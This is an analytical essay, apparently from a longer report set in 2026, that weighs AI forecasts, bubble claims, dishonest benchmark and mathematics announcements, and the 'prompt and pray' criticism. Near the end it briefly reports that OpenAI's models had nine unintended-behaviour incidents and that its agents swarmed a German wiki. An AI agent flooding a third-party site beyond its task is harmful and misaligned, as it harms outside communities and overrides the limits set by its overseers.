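In March 2025 Amodei said he expected that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code everywhere. By that standard the forecast failed badly, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported later that year.

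Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested Amodei's forecast generously, by looking only at his own company. Seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to shared projects, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

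Redwood Research also estimated how much credit a doubter deserved. It took Amodei's forecast to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. One standard way to compare two forecasters is to look at the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

advantage in bits = log₂(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

Someone who had given failure a 75% chance would beat Amodei by log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.1 bits. A one-bit lead means having given the true outcome twice the probability. A lead of that size is modest, and it takes many such questions to tell skill from luck.

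Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). That is a year after Amodei's deadline, though the company may have passed 90% some months earlier. Redwood Research had expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months in total. Daring Fireball had expected to laugh at the forecast a year on, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) says Amodei was wrong mainly because he had put it too simply.

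Amodei was right about the direction but too confident about the date. Even given the later figure, his "absolutely true" claim is a clearer case of hype than the original forecast, because it was about the present and his company could have checked it.

An AI that writes 90% of the code also isn't necessarily doing 90% of the work. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, their share would fall to about 2% without their doing any less. Much of the extra code may also be of little value. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI really did write 90% of the code, though a reader objected that the code would have to be much worse for this to be true.

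### How the choice of examples affects the score

A list of famous predictions is a biased sample. Journalists remember striking claims better than careful ones, and claims with short deadlines are the first to be tested. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it checked mostly overestimated progress, but noted that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Vague predictions are not scored, which favours the people who make them.

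Selective examples can also easily make either side look foolish. In an essay on AI illusions, Pieraccini lists six forecasts Bill Gates has made since 1997 of when speech recognition would become mainstream: 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015. Adding all six to the table would make the optimists look much worse, and adding every mistaken claim that LLMs would never have some ability would do the same to the sceptics.

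A fairer method is to have many people answer the same questions in advance, as a group called Sage did with a survey about AI in 2025. Ajeya Cotra registered her answers in December 2024. When she later scored them in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, other participants also underestimated revenue, predicting about half of what the leading AI companies took in combined. So informed forecasters did not generally exaggerate how much customers would pay in 2025.

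Epoch AI, which also analysed the survey, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. A survey that attracted mainly such people would therefore lean towards optimism too. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes and grades its own predictions, counted two hits, five partial successes and three misses among its ten from 2025.

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their forecasts for advanced AI earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

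Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is not hype, and these forecasters have not always moved in the same direction. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, saying that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it. The title was therefore more alarming than their forecast, and it is fair to criticize them for that. The new forecast is easier to test than the open-ended promises Belsunces Gonçalves describes, because much of it can be checked at the end of 2027, when Marcus's bet with Brundage also comes due.

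### The case that AI is a bubble

Marcus's financial argument does not depend on whether LLMs can become AGI. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) repeats the argument he has made since 2023 that AI companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead for long. They compete by cutting prices, while training and running models stays expensive, so profits are hard to make. He adds that unreliable models give many customers a poor return. He also points to Nvidia, which invested in companies that then bought its chips, making demand look healthier than it might otherwise have.

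Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence on both sides. The figures come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
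| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, which suggests that customers get some value from the product. The operating loss was small compared with revenue, and the company would have made an operating profit without about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing power bought under short-term contracts.

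Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Marcus dismisses the one profitable quarter as the product of a craze for heavy AI use and subsidies from Musk.

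The spending commitments are better evidence for Marcus. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is over thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. The payments will be spread over many years, and the company expects long-term capacity to cost less than what it rents now. But Anthropic can afford the payments only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, so the price competition Marcus predicted is real, though so far its effect is small compared with revenue growth.

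Share prices fell sharply that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). A week later, Marcus reported that over six months Nvidia had lost 29% of its value, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. On 16 November, he wrote in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) that the current bubble was pretty much over, and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares three days later.

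Anthropic raised roughly $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day even though the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that the company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion. That was below both the $2 trillion Marcus said it had hoped for and the $1.5 trillion he thought it would be lucky to get. He was right that enthusiasm had cooled, but wrong to suggest that investors might not buy.

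The basis for one of his reasons also changed within days. He expected Nvidia to stop financing its customers because Huang had resigned and the interim chief executive was more cautious, but Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Timing matters in judging his September 2025 call of "peak bubble". Oracle's shares fell about 61% over the next fourteen months, but the Nasdaq kept rising for another year and, even after its losses in autumn 2026, stood higher than at any time in September 2025.

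### Why a good technology can be a bad investment

The price of a share depends on expected profits, so investors can lose money on a product that works. In the simplest model, with profits that grow at a steady rate forever,

value of a company = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $1 billion next year and investors require a 10% return. If they expect profits to grow by 7% a year, the company is worth about $33 billion. If they lower that to 5%, it is worth $20 billion, or 40% less, even though its product is as good as before.

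Competition can have the same effect. If three companies sell equally capable models, customers can bargain prices down and keep most of the benefit. This would be true even of AGI, so a company could build it and still disappoint its shareholders. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, even though online shopping worked and later changed retail. Altman made a similar point in August 2025, when he said that in a bubble "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*).

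Much of the news behind the fall had little to do with models' abilities. Marcus himself cites Huang's resignation and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would slow the construction of data centres. The indexes reached their seven-month low on 19 November, one day before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither the fall nor the boom of the previous years is good evidence of how close AGI was.

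A crash could still delay AGI by making research harder to fund. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a JP Morgan projection that the data centres planned for 2026 to 2030 will cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The bank thought big technology companies and bond investors could probably cover the roughly $700 billion needed in 2026, but that the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would exceed what those markets can currently supply. If lenders refused to provide the rest, labs would have to train smaller models or find cheaper methods, whether or not LLMs could reach AGI.

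## Whether the field has become intellectually dishonest

The charge of intellectual dishonesty is that people presented evidence in a way they knew, or could easily have known, would mislead. A company can miss its forecasts and lose its investors' money while being honest about both. In most of the documented cases, a company reported a real result but left out information that would have made it less impressive.

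### Lies, omissions and mistakes

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 90% on a difficult exam, and readers come away with too high an opinion of the model. This could have happened in at least five ways:

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The company knows that the real score was 70%. | Internal results or messages that reveal what it knew |
| Misleading by omission | The model sat the exam 30 times, and the company reports only the best score. | The missing fact, and proof that the company had it |
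| Self-deception | Nobody checks whether the model trained on the questions, because nobody wants to know. | An easy and obvious check that the team skipped |
| Secrecy | The company won't explain how it trained the model. | The refusal itself, which is dishonest only if the company implies something that the hidden facts contradict |
| Honest error | A bug in the grading software raised the score. | Reasonable care beforehand |

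Lying is the hardest form of dishonesty to prove, because proving it requires evidence of what someone believed. A quick correction doesn't prove that a false claim was an honest mistake, since a company caught exaggerating on purpose would also want to correct it quickly.

### Warnings from inside the field

AI researchers have made similar complaints about one another for half a century. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named routines after the abilities they hoped to produce. Someone who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may convince himself, and then his readers, that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone. He was describing self-deception more than fraud. He also wanted researchers to publish careful accounts of what had failed.

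His test still works. The higher scores in mathematics are just as impressive when a "reasoning model" is called a "model that writes out steps before it answers", but the claim that a model "understands your business" is much weaker when reworded as "has your documents in its input".

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt brought the complaint up to date in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They listed four common faults in research papers:

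- Authors present speculation as explanation. One famous paper stated why its training technique worked as if this were known, and later experiments cast doubt on the reason.
- Authors don't identify what caused an improvement. Several new designs for language models seemed better than an older one until other researchers tuned the settings of the old one with equal care.
- Authors add mathematics that impresses readers without helping them. A paper on a popular training method included a proof that didn't cover the networks people used it for, and the proof turned out to be wrong.
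- Authors use words with misleading everyday meanings, which was McDermott's complaint.

Lipton and Steinhardt included their own papers in the criticism. They mostly blamed the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and the rewards for quick success. Readers could find these faults by studying the papers, but the leading labs now often publish results with little or no description of the method.

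### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

*OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, objected that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts.

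There is no evidence that Weil knew his claim was false. But he could easily have found out, because only days before, his colleague Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar find as a literature search. Asking Bloom would also have settled it. The claim therefore meets the weaker half of the definition of dishonesty, and the most likely explanation is self-deception. The claim was also unnecessary, since finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians.

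Seven months later, an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem, the planar unit distance problem from 1946, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* mentions. Weil's claim was still false when he made it, but the people who laughed at him would have been wrong to conclude that LLMs could never solve one.

### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and companies advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

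Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score can raise that score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. If 27 equally good versions have ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators replied that some versions are better than others, so choosing the best one isn't cheating. That is fair, and if the site rates the chosen version again on new votes, most of the luck disappears. But a company that tests 27 versions also learns what the site's voters like, an advantage that a small research group with one entry lacks. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though their interest in the outcome doesn't affect the count of 27.

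Meta's other decision is harder to defend. It promoted the high rating of a version tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. When the site tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had called the tuned version "experimental", so the company did not completely conceal the difference. In January 2026, LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the model was released, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions for different tests. He had left Meta by then and hadn't run the Llama team, but outsiders rarely get even this much evidence of what people inside a company knew.

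### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. That day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Most people learned of this only in January, after someone who had worked on the project complained publicly. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

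Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement, so the score may have been genuine. The omission still mattered because a reader who knew about the funding would have wanted o3's score on problems that OpenAI couldn't see, and Epoch AI was already preparing a set of these. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove the December figure false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with much more computation and had said at the launch that it used an aggressive setting.

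### When the test is in the training data

The main worry about FrontierMath was contamination, which means that a model has trained on the questions or answers of the test it is taking. It often happens by accident, because people post test questions on the web and developers collect the web. If a model gets every leaked question right,

reported score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true score

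A model with a true score of 60% would get 68% if a fifth of the questions had leaked. A better model with a true score of 65% and no leaked questions would appear worse.

Researchers can estimate the effect by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, but the leading ones scored about the same on both sets.

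Later measurements on software are more worrying. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in well-known open-source projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tested whether models could name the file containing a bug from the text of the bug report alone. Without seeing the code, the best model was right up to 76% of the time. The best result on projects outside the benchmark was 53%. Some of that gap may arise because the benchmark's projects are famous and their code appears all over the web, rather than because test answers leaked.

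In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce the original fixes, or exact details of the tasks, from memory. It had also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and judged that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answer is the most likely to pass a test that demands a function name the instructions never mention.

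Testers can also use a contest before its solutions reach the web. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, cited one such test, in which nearly all the leading models scored under 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The same models did well on older contests, but those asked only for a final answer while the olympiad required full proofs, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Four months later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus and Davis, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called these "impressive accomplishments" but noted that neither company had revealed much about its system.

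Contamination becomes dishonest when a company advertises a score despite knowing about the contamination or avoiding an easy check for it. Contamination is a much weaker objection to the results of 2026, because a proof that nobody had written can't have been in the training data, though the ideas behind it could have been.

### OpenAI's mathematics from August to October 2026

In August, OpenAI published ten results found by Astra and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that a proof about packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions depended on an argument that OpenAI presented as new, though Steven Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. It also reports that a result about mathematical groups combined ideas from papers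 published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

Miller thinks that OpenAI deliberately ignored earlier work and that this points to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, blames "the big PR machine" and says OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give proper credit in the paper. If he is right, people at OpenAI already knew of work that contradicted the press release, which is good evidence that the company misled by omission. Miller's accusation needs more evidence, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it, and that would be careless rather than deliberate.

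Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but also left out how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

The dispute in September was about credit. OpenAI had heard rumours that other people's AI had solved famous problems, and put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working privately on a closely related problem using OpenAI's tools. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had found an almost identical solution to one part of the problem. He questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach. Altman replied that the approaches "appear to be different".

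*OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, two days before Buckmaster contacted the company. OpenAI denied looking at the pair's data, but *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that it also said it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A company trying to deceive people would probably have left that out. But outsiders can't confirm or rule out the suspicion, because only OpenAI has the training data and the agents' records.

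On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI explained the fault in each withdrawn paper and revised another 14. OpenAI therefore withdrew or revised 17 papers, or 2.4% of the total, within three days. The true share with errors could be higher, since nobody could have read all the papers by then. But the sign error looks like an honest mistake, and OpenAI handled it as a careful mathematician would.

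Marcus (2026) made a better complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objecting that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the system's design, its training, its failure rate or whether it used Lean while searching for proofs. He concluded that readers couldn't tell whether the system was a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever".

A standard for such releases already existed. AGMAI, an unpaid group of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies, had published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week earlier, after more than 600 mathematicians replied to its survey. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice, and it followed some of it:

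| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | An average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How many similar problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Its own repository on GitHub |
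| Computer-checkable proofs where possible | Lean code for about 45% of the papers, by the Xena Project's count |

Marcus was wrong that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the failure rate. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate roughly 9%. If Astra had the same success rate in August, ten solutions would have taken over 100 attempts and cost up to about $215,000 instead of $20,000. Marcus did warn readers that he had written in a hurry before a flight.

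Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the model's skill extends beyond mathematics without knowing how the company trained it. This secrecy doesn't make the theorems false, but it would become misleading if OpenAI used the theorems to advertise general intelligence while hiding details that suggested otherwise.

OpenAI also cited AGMAI without mentioning that the group's recommendations begin with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. Near the end of its post, OpenAI argues that such testing is important. The post does link to the recommendations, so readers could easily find the request.

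Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. The *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy responding in a similar way when Ramanujan, who was self-taught, sent him pages of strange new formulas. Whatever the merits of the complaint, publishing work that nobody requested is not dishonest.

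### The critics' own record

The same standard applies to critics. In 2020, Marcus and Davis published a set of questions that GPT-3 had answered badly, including the one about grape juice in the cranberry juice. They had first tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropped those it answered sensibly, and kept no record of how many they dropped. This is the same fault as announcing ten solved problems without the failures. To their credit, they explained how they had chosen the questions on a page accompanying the article, and warned that the questions were not a representative sample. But Marcus used the juice example again in his 2022 "hitting a wall" essay, and readers of that essay had no way to know how he and Davis had chosen it.

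Critics also cite failures after the evidence for them has changed. Marcus wrote in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* in October 2025 that Apple's puzzle study had "confirmed" that LLMs still couldn't cope with problems unlike their training data. He did not mention that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had been impossible to solve, which Lawsen had pointed out four months earlier. The study's main finding survived that correction, so the omission is minor, but Marcus would expect a company to include such a detail.

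Critics who drop a test after a machine passes it can still be honest, as Chollet was when he accepted o3's success on his puzzles. Marcus's view is harder to test, because he counted the failures on Apple's puzzles as support for it and later counted Astra's success on the ARC games as support too. A critic who does this should say what result would count against him. Marcus has done so for AGI as a whole, in his bet with Brundage, but not for his claim about symbols.

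The worst recent lapse involved the Riemann proof. The day Alpöge released it, a woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student announced that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day. Two days after that, she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Singal (2026) found in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that accounts with 170,000 to 264,000 followers had shared her claims, and says that Marcus took her side and helped spread them.

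Doubt was reasonable on the first day, and even Aaronson, who bet on the proof, had some. People who shared the debunking after the certification have less excuse, because they could have found the community's statement in a minute. Most of them probably believed what they shared, as Weil probably believed his post about the Erdős problems. Marcus himself was praising the result within two days of its release.

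### What outsiders can now check

Defenders of the field can point to practices that were rare a few years ago. The most important is computer-checked proof, because readers don't have to trust the company that releases it. noze points out that anyone checking whether the Lean code for the ten results in August proves what OpenAI said it proves has to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. But computer checking protects readers only against false theorems. Lean can't detect a missing citation or a misleading press release, which were the complaints that August.

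Companies have also begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but may have to remove confidential information or delay publication. Evaluators with this kind of access could find out things that other outsiders can't, such as how many versions of a model a company tested before it announced a score.

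Outside evaluators still depend on the cooperation of the company they evaluate. The Associated Press reported that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. One said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. All three said they feared staff had become less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but employees elsewhere may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

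AGMAI has no such access and can only give advice, but it is also harder to pressure. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members take no money from AI companies and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

The third part of the defence is that the field publishes failures, which is close to what McDermott asked for in 1976. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on scores the company itself had advertised. In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed nine incidents in which its models behaved in unintended ways, according to Last Week in AI (2026). But companies choose which failures to publish. The same month, Kahn reported in his newsletter that OpenAI had stayed quiet after its agents swarmed a German wiki.

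### A field, a few companies or a set of rewards

The evidence doesn't support the charge that the whole field has become intellectually dishonest. A mathematician corrected the claim about Erdős problems within days, and Hassabis and LeCun joined in. AI researchers exposed the private testing on Chatbot Arena and measured contamination in the benchmarks their colleagues use. Few of these cases would be public if the whole field were dishonest.

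The case against particular companies is stronger. Meta promoted a score from a model that people couldn't download, and OpenAI twice presented mathematical results as newer than they were. These cases justify distrust of a company's first announcement, but they don't establish that it lies about what its models can do. Marcus had Llama 4 in mind when he accused the sellers of LLMs in April 2025, and LeCun's later remark largely supports him on that model. Applied to the whole industry, the accusation fits badly with the next year and a half, when models improved faster than most people expected.

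Incentives explain much of the pattern. The mistakes in these cases all made a company's results look better than they were, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes make them look worse. The sample is small and biased, because outsiders look hardest for exaggeration and companies usually fix unflattering errors before they publish. But good results also attract more attention than corrections, which would push errors in one direction. OpenAI's post announcing the October release had 15.2 million views by the next day, while the company announced the three withdrawals in a history file in the repository. Even practices that favour nobody can make comparisons unreliable. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* found that xAI had graded its own model's answers to one mathematics contest without much transparency, and called the practice common.

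People are still responsible for how they respond to the field's rewards, and someone at Meta had to decide which model to submit. But replacing a few executives probably wouldn't solve the problem, because their successors would have the same reasons to exaggerate. A rule requiring every announcement to state how many models and problems the company tried, and how many attempts it made, would have prevented much of the trouble with Chatbot Arena and the August proofs. A company could follow this rule without revealing how it trains its models.

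## The "pray and prompt" criticism

Critics use the phrase "pray and prompt", or more often "prompt and pray", for building a product by guesswork, which a company can do even if it reports its results honestly. Alan Nichol, a co-founder of the chatbot software company Rasa, writes on its blog that he uses "prompt and pray" for approaches that claim to make LLMs behave reliably but "actually do no such thing". It is unclear whether he coined the phrase, or who first reversed the words.

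The criticism has three targets:

- **Products that depend on a prompt**, such as a chatbot that handles refunds by following written instructions.
- **Software written by prompting**, where a model writes the code but the finished program may not contain a model at all.
- **Research done by prompting**, where someone questions a model, often one that only its owner can inspect, and reports what it produced.

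The argument behind it has three premises:

1. Small changes in a prompt's wording change the results unpredictably.
2. Nobody can explain why one wording works and another doesn't.
3. Engineers can rely on something only if they can predict how it will behave.

Critics conclude that when a prompt works, it is by luck. This argument applies best to products that rely on prompts. It applies less well to generated code, which usually runs the same way every time and which people can read and test like any other code.

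### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

The complaint is older than chatbots. In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading AI conference, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had developed useful metals, dyes and glass while believing false theories, but he was uneasy about using methods that nobody understood in healthcare and public debate. He described a team whose training failed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. The error rate rose from under 25% to nearly 100%. He wanted researchers to run simple experiments more often to find out why methods work.

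LeCun disagreed publicly within days. He argued that engineering has usually come before theory, as when people built telescopes before they understood optics and steam engines before they understood thermodynamics. He also thought the accusation was dangerous, because a similar demand for theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over a decade even though the networks worked.

LeCun was right about the history, and the progress of neural networks since 2017 supports him. But engineers without a theory need to test more, as boiler makers did when they learned to test a boiler at a higher pressure than it would face in use. The third premise is therefore true only if "predict" includes predictions based on tests. Rahimi was asking for experiments too. People who build with prompts can do without a theory if they test thoroughly.

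### How much the wording matters

The best-known evidence for the first premise is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They changed only a prompt's formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. At the extreme, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two formats with the same meaning. But across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was only 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

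Some of this sensitivity comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six tests. On one set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, under the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers. When another LLM judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues also mostly scored models by ranking the possible answers, so their largest gaps may be partly due to the scoring.

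Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their results support a weaker claim. When they had people check the answers to a sample of questions, all 12 versions of the prompt led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% of the hardest science questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random draws can't explain the differences.

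A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Two prompts might each handle 90 of 100 letters correctly but fail on a different ten. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found this kind of pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, and one wording was rarely best for everything. A stable average is little help to a customer whose request fails. Sadrieh also nearly halved this variation in some models by changing how they were trained, with little loss of accuracy, so the variation isn't a fixed property of LLMs.

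Results for newer models are mixed. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about causes almost equally well under eight combinations of prompt and content, while a smaller Gemini model varied more. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered prompts reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance less when it reasoned step by step. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 lost about 15 points to typing errors in its reasoning mode, more than in its standard mode. The last two studies tested different companies' models, so reasoning may help some models and not others.

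Wording can matter more when a request has no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how original it was. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six similar wordings, with verbs such as "imagine", "picture" and "envision".

Advice about prompts also goes out of date. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse, while Qwen models still benefited. The first premise therefore exaggerates how much wording affects a good model's average score on questions with clear answers. It is more accurate about individual answers and open-ended requests.

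### Developers who can't predict their own prompts

In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a prompt as a program if it runs inside software and handles inputs that its author hasn't seen, such as a prompt that takes the transcript of any meeting and lists one person's tasks. They interviewed 20 developers who write such prompts. Experienced programmers normally learn to predict what their code will do, but developers who had written dozens of prompts still struggled to predict how a model would respond. Liang and colleagues describe prompt writing as "rapid and unsystematic". It is also hard to find which prompt caused a mistake when one prompt's output feeds into another.

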